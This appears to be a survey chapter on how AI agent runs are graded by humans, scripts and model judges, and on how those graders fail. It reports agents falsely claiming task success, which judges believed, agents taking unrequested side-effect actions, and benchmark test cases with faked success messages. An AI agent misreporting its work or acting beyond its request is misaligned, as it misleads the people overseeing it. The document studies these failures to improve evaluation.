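Human judges' time is expensive. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used 850 recordings of desktop tasks, which professional annotators had made and then reviewed. Review alone took about three hours per recording. Although the annotators had made each recording to satisfy the task's instruction, the reviewers couldn't resolve their doubts about 327 of them, so the benchmark doesn't use those as examples of correct runs.

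People also disagree with one another. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft paper, had two people judge each of 103 web tasks. They agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 79.6% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's κ corrects for:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' κ was 0.57 for the outcome and 0.45 for whether the agent had worked well.

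The annotators then read an automatic verifier's reasoning about the same runs and changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose. The annotator had trusted the agent's method and missed the cheaper car, and later said they had become more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

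### What a model judge receives and returns

A model judge is a language model that reads evidence about a run and returns a verdict. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested a simple judge for agents that use websites. Its prompt contains the user's goal, the agent's actions and stated reasoning at each step, and the final page, shown as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements). The judge answers a few fixed questions, including whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions in a loop.

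A judge can also work as an agent. In *AgentHorizon*, some judges get a folder with a log and a screenshot of every step, and choose which files to open. They return PASS or FAIL with a short reason, a confidence level and, for a failure, the type of mistake. With GPT-5.5, this cost about $0.40 per run.

Other judges score a run against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A judge could also receive the list of database changes that a frame condition uses. For the dinner task, that list would show the changed privacy setting even if no screenshot did.

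### Judges and scripts on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* was the first large study to compare model judges and scripted graders against expert labels. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. The table gives results for the 1,106 runs in the test set.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
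| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge, accessibility tree | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The scripts rejected nearly half of the correct runs. One script required the answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave it in a full sentence. The judges accepted more of the correct runs, but at least 30% of the runs they passed were wrong.

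The judges' precision would be higher with better agents. Only about 27% of the runs were correct, so the judges had many more chances to accept an incorrect run than a correct one. The published figures imply that the GPT-4o judge passed roughly 13% of incorrect runs, compared with 4% for the scripts.

Many of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. Another user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the shopping cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

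The judges did much worse on side effects. The GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree found 91.7% of the runs that experts had marked as having side effects, but its precision was 7.7%. That works out to flagging about 860 of the 1,106 runs to find 66 of the 72 with side effects. The most precise judge, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only 14.1% precision and missed more than half of those runs.

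All these models are now old, and the expert labels aren't perfect. A second annotator agreed with 89.3% of the labels for one agent on one benchmark. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the benchmark counts as successes and rejected eight.

### Swapped instructions in AgentHorizon

*AgentHorizon* tests newer judges on runs that look finished but don't match the request. Its annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Combining the first instruction with the recording of the second produces a wrong run. For the dinner task, one instruction might ask for the three payment requests, and the other might ask for the same requests plus a text message to the manager. The second recording would be wrong for the first instruction because the message is a harmful extra.

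The benchmark has 523 correct and 850 wrong combinations. The table covers the harder 528, on which three other models together gave at least six wrong verdicts in 24 attempts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two preceding columns.

| Judge | Correct runs accepted | Wrong runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, choosing what to open | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, given everything at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
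| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing what to open | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, choosing what to open | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, choosing what to open | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given everything at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Gemini and the second Qwen judge have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Gemini rejects a third of the correct runs and Qwen accepts more than a third of the wrong ones. On the easier 683 combinations, the four judges that chose what to open scored between 86.3% and 94.6%. The harder set therefore shows where judges fail more than how well they do on an average run. The wrong runs are also all near misses made by people, and they include none of the loops and crashes that agents produce.

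A quarter of the wrong runs achieved the goal but included an unrequested action that created cost, risk, exposure or cleanup. The benchmark calls these bad side effects. In one of these runs, the recording included an unrequested post to a company-wide Slack channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mistake type in 24.1% of the 232 bad side effects, and no other judge in the main comparison exceeded 12.1%. A judge that rejects a run but calls the problem a misunderstanding also counts as wrong here, so GPT-5.5 did not necessarily accept the other 75.9%. On the harder set, it accepted about 30 wrong runs of any type. Even if all 30 were bad side effects, it rejected about 77 of the 107 in that set, or 72%. The 24.1% is mainly a reason not to rely on a judge's explanation to separate bad side effects from milder mistakes.

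Finding where a run went wrong is also hard. TRAVERSE, the benchmark in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), tests whether judges can identify the first mistake in real runs of coding, computer-use and science agents. The best of six frontier judges identified it in less than a third of runs, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

### Repairing judges with rubrics and better evidence

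One reply to these results is that the judges had vague criteria or poor evidence, and that both can improve. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for web tasks, is a careful attempt at this. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run.
2. The verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps the best few per criterion.
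3. It scores the rubric from the agent's text and actions, then again with the screenshots. A discrepancy may expose a claim the agent invented.
4. A separate pass looks for unrequested actions with material side effects that the rubric has not already penalised.
5. The verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Rubrics, like tests, can be overspecified. One task was to find a concert in Nashville and then songs by the performers. An early rubric also gave points for ticket information and two sets of links, none of which the user had requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed under that rubric, but scored 5 out of 6 and passed under one limited to what the task needed. At one point, the verifier also wrote and scored the rubric in a single step, which led the model to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

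The separate search catches side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate. In one run, the user asked for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, and the agent also added the part to the shopping cart. A side effect like this almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it only partly lowers a second score for how well the agent worked.

The verifier wrongly accepts far fewer runs than two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. The 140 in-house runs and 106 runs labelled by outside annotators all came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent.

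| Judge | Model | In-house: wrong runs accepted | In-house: correct runs rejected | Outside: wrong runs accepted | Outside: correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

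Giving the two older judges a newer model mostly made them stricter. The Universal Verifier accepts fewer wrong runs than either of them when all three use the same model, so its design helps. It still rejects almost a third of correct runs.

The outside results favor the verifier because they use the labels that annotators gave after reading its verdicts. Against the annotators' first, independent labels, it accepted 5% of wrong runs but rejected 62% of correct ones. Its κ with those labels was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another holds only for the later labels. Some of the changed labels were real corrections, as with the Porsche. Annotators may have made other changes because they deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't separate the two.

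The paper gives no separate error rate for the side-effect search. Across three benchmarks, the verifier reported between 0.2 and 2 side effects per 100 runs. Side effects could be rare, or the verifier could be missing many of them.

Other measurements support giving judges better evidence. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the application before choosing what to check. On AndroidWorld's phone tasks, it accepted 7.7% of wrong runs, compared with 15.4% for a judge that uses a vision-language model. On OSWorld, the figures were 13.9% and 27.9%. The verifier also gave no verdict on 18% of the phone runs and 22% of the OSWorld runs, which probably explains some of the improvement.

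More evidence doesn't help every judge. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 12.3 points higher when it could choose which files to open, while Qwen 3.6 27B's was 7.2 points lower. The two setups differed in other ways too, so file access may not be the only cause. In *AgentRewardBench*, a GPT-4o mini judge that got both the screenshot and the accessibility tree had slightly lower precision than one that got only the screenshot. But judges can also have too little evidence. In a control experiment for *AgentHorizon*, a judge that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing.

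These results suggest that rubrics and better evidence can sharply reduce false acceptances, but often make judges reject more correct runs. The results don't show that a judge can reliably find harmful extras on its own.

### Passing tests and getting code merged

Maintainers already act as human judges in software projects when they decide whether to merge a proposed change. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder. METR used human-written changes as a baseline to adjust for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, and still found that they would not have merged roughly half of the contributions that had passed the tests.

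According to a summary by daily.dev, the reasons for rejection included poor code quality, failures of the main function and damage to unrelated code. Damage to unrelated code is a harmful extra, and a failure of the main function is an ordinary false acceptance. But a poorly written change can do everything the issue asks and still be too hard to maintain, so the tests' false acceptance rate is probably well below one half. Wang and colleagues, who looked only at behaviour, estimated that 11% of the accepted patches in their sample were wrong.

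METR also cautions that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may be different now.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' question. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a grading method that combines several tools:

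- Ordinary tests check behaviour, and commands check that the project still builds and meets its style rules.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- A scope check can limit which files the agent changes and how many lines it adds. A model can also check whether the changes stay within a particular part of a file.
- A model grades qualities such as readability against written criteria.

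Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they wouldn't merge a change that failed it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. If the maintainer has made the scope check a blocker, a correct fix can score zero because it includes an unnecessary edit.

A model can also adapt the tests to the agent's solution, for instance when the solution uses a different function name, and the adapted tests then run normally. This addresses the problem OpenAI found with `get_annotation`, but a model that edits tests could loosen them too much.

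Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) largely keeps this method but has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, when a user reports a bug, a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in closely related code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch in October, 45.5%.

Thoroughness makes it harder to define an unrequested change. The second fix goes beyond the literal request, but the agent may lose points for leaving it out, while tidying a neighbouring function may break the scope rule. A maintainer can tell the two apart because only the second fix is needed to solve the user's problem. Such judgements can be disputed. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 used the required new function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the code failed a blocker because a later change to the function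 would affect only the first line.

### Dividing the work between scripts and judges

These graders treat harmful extras differently, so their success rates don't mean the same thing.

| Grader | How it handles unrequested changes | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* labels | A separate question about side effects | None by itself |
| *AgentHorizon* labels | A category of failure, if the change causes cost, risk, exposure or cleanup | FAIL |
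| Universal Verifier | A separate search after scoring the rubric | Almost always FAIL |
| FrontierCode | Limits on files, lines and location | Score of zero if the limit is a blocker |

The measurements suggest a division of labour. Scripts should decide anything that has an exact answer, and judges should decide what wording means and whether a known change is acceptable. For the dinner task:

| Question | Who decides | Evidence |
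|---|---|---|
| Do the requests go to the right accounts for $30 each? | Script | Account identifiers and amounts |
| Are there exactly three new requests? | Script | Count of new records |
| Did anything else change? | Script | Difference between the starting and final states |
| Is the description clear, polite and discreet? | Model judge | The description, its recipient and the user's request |
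| Is an extra note about who has paid acceptable? | Model judge, or a person if the stakes are high | The note and the user's instructions |

The script has already listed any changed setting, so the judge no longer has to search a hundred screenshots for it, and doesn't need the agent's own account of the run, which misled judges in *AgentRewardBench*. The judge shouldn't be able to overrule the script on anything the script can check exactly, or a persuasive explanation could turn Ben's duplicate request into a PASS. The ARE verifier, which divides the work similarly, was far more precise than a judge alone.

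This arrangement still depends on what the scripts can record, and the list of changes would omit any disclosure that left no stored record. *AgentHorizon* gave its judges only screenshots and action logs, so its results don't show how well the same models would assess a complete list of changes.

People can then concentrate on the cases that neither scripts nor judges settle. They should record their own verdict before reading the judge's reasoning, since annotators in the Microsoft study changed one judgement in six after seeing it. If the two verdicts differ, they can check the disputed point against the evidence.

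## Testing the grader with correct and incorrect runs

A grader's author can find many of its mistakes before an agent triggers them by testing the grader on runs whose correct verdict is already known. Disagreements between a person and the grader reveal mistakes only afterward. The tests need valid variants to catch false rejections and near misses, which are runs with one thing wrong, to catch false acceptances.

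Jahangirova and colleagues look for two kinds of error in program assertions. They generate tests to find correct states that an assertion rejects, and plant faults to find incorrect states that it accepts.

### Ten test runs for the dinner task

The table compares three graders. "Requests only" checks for a new $30 request to each of Ana, Ben and Chloe. "Nothing else" also requires exactly one request per person and forbids every other change, including new text messages. The third grader crashes on every run, and its author made it return FAIL when it crashes.

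| Run | Correct verdict | Requests only | Nothing else | Always crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL |
| Bills Chloe first | PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL |
| Learns who owes from text messages | PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL |
| Words the descriptions differently | PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL |
| Texts Ben to ask if he paid in cash, then bills all three | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
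| Does nothing | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| Leaves out Chloe | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| Bills Ben twice | FAIL | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| Makes future payments public | FAIL | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| Texts the coworkers' manager | FAIL | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| **True positive rate (TPR)** | | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| **True negative rate (TNR)** | | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| **TPR + TNR − 100** | | 40 | 80 | 0 |

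The score in the last row is 100 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that always returns the same verdict. Accuracy is less useful because it depends on the proportion of correct runs. The grader that always crashes is right on half of these ten runs, but it would be right on 90% of a set with five correct and 45 incorrect runs.

The "nothing else" grader wrongly fails only the run in which the agent asks Ben about cash. Its author can fix this by permitting text messages to the diners, and should then repeat all ten tests. Permitting every text message would also let the message to the manager pass.

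### Mutation testing and equivalent mutants

Software testers use mutation testing to find out how many faults a set of tests would catch. They make copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and run the tests on every copy. A mutant that passes all the tests usually reveals a gap in them. But some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them. Testers call copies with such changes equivalent mutants, and no general procedure can identify all of them.

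An evaluator can test a grader by mutating a correct run and checking whether the grader detects the change, as Abrich did with AppWorld and WorkArena. Some altered runs will still do the task correctly. They correspond to equivalent mutants, which have no use in ordinary mutation testing, but here the grader has to accept them as valid variants. The evaluator must separate them from the near misses, or the grader will look worse than it is because its correct acceptances will be counted as errors.

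*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a paper on computer tasks that span several applications, tested 17,857 such mutations, and 5,929 of them (33%) went undetected. The checks may have been weak, or many of the undetected mutations may have been harmless.

*Veritas* checked whether altered results that passed the official tests were actually wrong, using 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, where agents work at a command line. The alterations included cutting the reference script short, multiplying a number by 1.1 and changing ≥ to >. The official tests accepted 90 of the 279 altered results. Inspection showed that 75 of those 90 still met every requirement, so only 15 were false acceptances.

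People can label altered runs quite reliably, at least on some tasks. For *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two annotators reviewed 200 results without seeing the intended labels. After resolving their disagreements, they agreed with 98% of the intended labels. The paper's grader made four mistakes on these results, and its errors mostly involved numerical tolerances and different ways to describe the same shape.

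An evaluator can also mutate the grader to test whether the set of runs is good enough. Suppose the evaluator removes the amount check from the "nothing else" grader, so that it checks only who received a request. Its verdicts on the ten dinner runs stay the same, because none of the runs has a wrong amount. The set therefore needs an eleventh run, in which the agent bills Chloe the wrong amount, $20.

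### Writing valid alternatives

Near misses are easier to produce than valid variants. A script can delete a step from any solution, but solving the task in a different way requires understanding what the task allows. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used coding agents to produce valid variants. The study used one agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 and another built on GPT-6.1 Sol to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training.

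Both models flagged any assertion in a task's tests that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, each agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the original fix in the flagged detail, then ran the tests on it. The audit counted a false rejection only if the tests rejected such a patch.

It found false rejections in 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Both models upheld the finding for 963 of them, and only one did for the other 128. A rejected patch is stronger evidence than a judgement based on reading the tests, which is how Aggarwal and Hu flagged tasks. However, a model still has to decide whether the patch is a reasonable solution, and an agent looking for a failure may write a contrived patch. The models reviewed each other's patches and debated on 374 tasks, mostly ones where they disagreed or were unsure, and this cleared 171 of them.

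### VerifierBench

Writing a grader by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have started asking agents to do it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. An agent receives the same instructions and environment as an agent solving the task, and writes a grader without seeing the reference solution. The grader then judges a hidden set of runs. The benchmark has 4,993 test cases and 222 tasks taken from six existing benchmarks.

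| Test cases | Correct verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | PASS | 222 |
| Valid variants that differ in presentation | PASS | 840 |
| Valid variants with another implementation or route | PASS | 504 |
| Ordinary errors, such as unfinished work and near misses | FAIL | 2,629 |
| Attacks, such as a faked success message | FAIL | 798 |

The labels could be wrong, and so could the official graders of the original benchmarks. Yin and colleagues therefore screened every task with six checks:

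1. The official grader's verdict on each case must match the label that the case received when someone built it.
2. Repeating a case from the same starting state must give the same verdict.
3. Each recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact case and grader version that produced it.
4. Two cases that give the grader identical information must not have opposite labels.
5. The cases must expose three trivial graders, which accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference solution.
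6. If someone alters one check in the official grader, at least one verdict must change.

Yin and colleagues removed 45 of the original 267 tasks after confirming that they were defective. The 45 included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which were defective because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

They then had 19 models write graders, using the same agent software for all of them. The table shows six of the models, including the ones with the highest and lowest value in each column.

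| Model | Correct runs accepted (TPR) | Wrong runs rejected (TNR) | TPR + TNR − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models wrote graders that were better at rejecting wrong runs than at accepting correct ones. The gap was largest on tasks from benchmarks such as τ²-bench and AppWorld, where the grader has to judge an agent's actions or the resulting state. On these tasks, the graders accepted 27.7% of correct runs on average, compared with 40.2% on coding tasks and 79.2% on tasks that only require the right tool calls.

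The agent software also affects scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the best of the 36 combinations of model and software. Yin and colleagues tried four GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, which lowered all four scores, by 4 to 27 points. They didn't repeat the grader generation, so small differences may be due to chance.

Yin and colleagues analysed false rejections for nine models and found that 87.9% to 96.0% of them, depending on the model, came from graders that returned FAIL on every case of their task. The pattern was similar in a separate batch of 222 graders written by GPT-6-astra, where 123 accepted every correct run, 23 accepted some, and 76 accepted none. Testing each grader on one correct run would have exposed the 76 that accepted none. But an agent that writes a grader has no reference solution, so it would first have to solve the task itself to get a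 correct run.

One of the useless graders was for a banking task in which an agent must submit a customer's credit card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. To prevent unrelated changes, the agent that wrote the grader listed the tools a run could use, but it left out a permitted query that only reads the customer's dispute history. All nine correct test cases used this query, so the grader rejected them all. The agent that wrote the grader had tried to test it on a correct run of its own, but that run didn't include the query either. The test still returned FAIL, because the agent had used up its 20 permitted executions and couldn't replay the run.

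Even tests that the agent completes can miss this kind of mistake. A grader for a Django task rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although nothing in the task forbids this. All four correct patches edited such a file, so the grader rejected them. The agent had tested the grader with one correct patch and one wrong one, and both verdicts were right, but its correct patch edited a different file. More tests with patches to that other file wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each of the grader's conditions back to the task and testing it with a permitted variation, but they didn't measure whether this helps.

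Testing only for attacks would be misleading. On tasks where graders judge actions or state, the graders written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted no attacks but only 23.0% of correct runs.

### Veritas

*Veritas*, which has three authors in common with VerifierBench, tries to improve the graders that agents write. It adds three things to an existing coding agent called OpenCode:

- **A list of the available evidence.** The list tells the agent what the grader will receive. If the database can settle a question, the grader must go by the database, whatever the agent under test wrote in its messages.
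- **A library of 19,603 rules.** The rules cover requirements that a task may leave unstated, in fields such as finance, law and airline service.
- **Nine principles for writing graders.** They include accepting correct results in an unexpected form and rejecting a run that does nothing.

The paper compares this system with seven others, all using the model GLM-5.2. The scores are Cohen's κ between the generated graders' verdicts and the official ones, and a missing verdict counts as an error.

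| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science | 0.548 | 0.474 |

Every lead in the table is smaller than the 0.083 difference between two runs of Claude Code on τ²-bench. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, Codex did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

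The nine principles have a much larger effect. Without them, the score on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, well below the 0.563 that OpenCode reached with no additions. Knowing more rules had led the agent to write more assertions, many of which rejected correct runs. Even with the principles, the graders for Terminal-Bench accepted only 45% of reference solutions.

A task from TB-Science shows how a better grader can reject a wrong program even when the grader's author doesn't know the answers. An agent has to write a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment contains a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. OpenCode's grader checked only that the program returned a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. Veritas's grader simulated damage at three points it selected and required each answer to be within 3 cm of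 the correct point. It rejected the placeholder and accepted the reference solution.

### Mistakes in official graders

The official verdicts are a good standard only where the official graders work, so *Veritas* tested the graders too. For 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, it made near misses by removing a step from the reference solution or slightly changing an argument. It also made valid variants by adding something harmless, such as an extra read.

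| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grader judged every test run correctly | 89 |
| The grader rejected a run that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss | 33 |
| A run that did nothing passed the database comparison | 24 |

On the 33 tasks, the grader caught an average of 53% of the near misses. On 23 of the 24 tasks in the last row, only the database comparison affected the score, so an agent that did nothing got full marks.

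The grader never rejected a valid variant, but these variants were easy to accept because the grader compares final states, which extra reads don't change. Experts who reviewed τ²-bench runs for Vaghasiya and colleagues did find false rejections, though these were on the shop tasks.

DeepSWE uses hand-written tests designed to accept any implementation with the requested features. On 36 of 106 tasks, the reference patch still got full marks after one block of its changes was removed. MCP-Atlas uses a single model judge for its 500 tasks. The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it scored the same answer twice, and it rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks.

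*Veritas* concludes that official graders err mostly by accepting wrong runs, while generated graders err mostly by rejecting correct ones. The VerifierBench results fit the finding about generated graders. The finding about official graders may partly reflect the test runs, since the valid variants used on τ²-bench were all simple. The SWE-Gym audit checked existing tests specifically for false rejections and found them in nearly half the tasks.

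### Scoring that changes the evidence

A grader can return the right verdict and still cause wrong ones later. Chen found this in τ-bench's scoring function, which computes the target state by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution in it. The function reads the agent's final state before the reset, so the value it returns is correct. But it doesn't restore that state afterward, so a later check of the database would read the state left by the reference solution instead of the agent's.

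τ-bench's own runner uses the returned value and doesn't look at the database again, so its scores are unaffected. Chen's evaluation program, however, scored each run separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the results of the reference solution, so the program compared the reference solution with itself. The fault therefore lay in how the two programs worked together.

Chen's program recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls in a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. The replay seems trustworthy, since all 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character.

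The correction also changed the agents' ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, 98.0%, but fell to about 64% and third place. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% and moved into first place, though its lead over the next agent was too small to be conclusive.

Testing the grader with a run that does nothing would have exposed the problem. Chen built such a run, in which the agent changes no data and says goodbye, and it passed the database comparison.

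Three of the eight checks in Chen's audit use known answers: a run that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling must pass. The other five concern side effects. For example, scoring a run must not change its final state, scoring it twice must give the same verdict, and the order in which runs are scored must not affect the verdicts.

To test the checks, Chen planted 21 faults in scoring functions for two τ-bench domains and an artificial one. The checks detected 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and domain that demonstrably changed the function's behaviour. They missed one fault in all three domains, a scoring function that hides its own errors. Chen devised all the faults, so the checks may do less well on unfamiliar ones. Chen also tried to apply the method to a second, independently built benchmark, but its framework prevented this.

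Replayed reference solutions have contaminated other results too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 records of airline runs from HAL, an archive of agent evaluations. In 68% of them, the agent's list of actions included the grader's replay. Anyone who used these records to check what the agent did would attribute steps to it that it never took.

The same paper found that rescoring old τ²-bench runs can change their results. Newer criteria, or an environment rebuilt without the simulated user's tools, changed airline scores by −7 to +2.5 points and lowered some telecom scores by as much as 82 points. Evaluators should therefore record the grader and environment versions with each result.

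### Tools that don't match their documentation

Even a faultless grader can reward the wrong behaviour if the environment's tools don't work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* audited 34 tools in four benchmarks that change data or are documented as doing so. For most of them, the researchers turned each documented effect into a condition that a program could check. The program recorded the environment's state, called the tool, and checked whether the new state met the condition.

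In τ²-bench, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its documentation requires the line to be active, but someone disabled the code that checks this, so the tool adds data to a suspended line and bills the customer for it.

To see how this affects grading, the researchers took the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks that use the tool. In each one, they suspended the line just before the agent added data and restored it just afterwards. The official grader passed all 1,120 altered runs. After the researchers fixed the tool so that it rejected the suspended line, the grader failed all of them.

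None of the reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, so replaying them would never have revealed the fault. The researchers wrote the altered runs themselves, so the 1,120 passes don't show how often an agent would do this on its own.

MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with patient records, has a more basic problem because it never makes the changes that agents request. The tool still replies that each request was accepted and executed. The benchmark's paper explains this simplification, but neither the tool's description nor the instructions tell the agent about it. The grader then treats the reply as evidence that the record was changed. The reported success rate for these tasks therefore measures whether the agent sent a request with the right contents.

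The patient records in such a benchmark never change, so comparing them before and after a run would not reveal harmful extra actions, such as ordering a drug for the wrong patient. The grader would have to check every request the agent sent, including any that the task didn't call for.

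## How grader errors distort scores and selection

Tests with labelled runs reveal a grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). How far these errors distort a benchmark score also depends on the agent. If the agent really succeeds in a share *θ* of its runs, the grader passes a share

*r* = *θ* × TPR + (1 − *θ*) × FPR

The table shows what happens to 1,000 runs when a grader accepts 80% of correct runs and 10% of incorrect ones.

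| True success rate | Correct runs passed | Incorrect runs passed | Reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 17% | 0.47 |
| 33% | 267 | 67 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 45% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 720 | 10 | 73% | 0.99 |

This grader overstates the success rate of weak agents and understates that of strong ones. The two errors cancel when the true success rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is one third here. At that rate the score is correct, even though a fifth of the passed runs are wrong. The grader also shrinks differences between agents, because each point of real improvement raises the score by only TPR + TNR − 1 = 0.7 points.

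### Correcting the score

Solving the equation for *θ* gives a correction:

*θ* = (*r* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

After correction, a reported score of 45% becomes (0.45 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 50%, and 17% becomes 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

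The formula works only when TPR + TNR is greater than 1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the same condition as TPR > FPR, meaning that the judge does better than random guessing. The error rates from the labelled runs must also hold for the runs being scored. Suppose someone measured a TNR of 0.70 on near misses, but the grader rejects 90% of the agent's ordinary failures. The formula would then turn a raw score of 45% into 30%, which is much further from the true score of 50%.

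Even with the right rates, the correction adds uncertainty. For *n* graded runs, *m*₁ labelled correct runs and *m*₀ labelled incorrect runs, its variance is approximately

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *θ*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Suppose the grader passes 45% of 500 runs, and people label 200 other runs by the same agent, half of which are correct. The usual 95% interval around the raw score is 45% ± 4.4 points, which excludes the true rate. The corrected estimate is 50% ± 9.4 points.

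An evaluator could instead ignore the grader and use the 200 human labels alone. A third option is prediction-powered inference, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare with the correction formula. It starts from the success rate in the labelled runs, then adjusts that rate according to whether the grader passes more or fewer of the other runs. Their variance formulas give these intervals for the example:

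| Method | With 500 graded runs | With unlimited graded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 6.9 points | ± 6.9 points |
| Correction formula | ± 9.4 points | ± 7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weighting | ± 5.6 points | ± 4.9 points |

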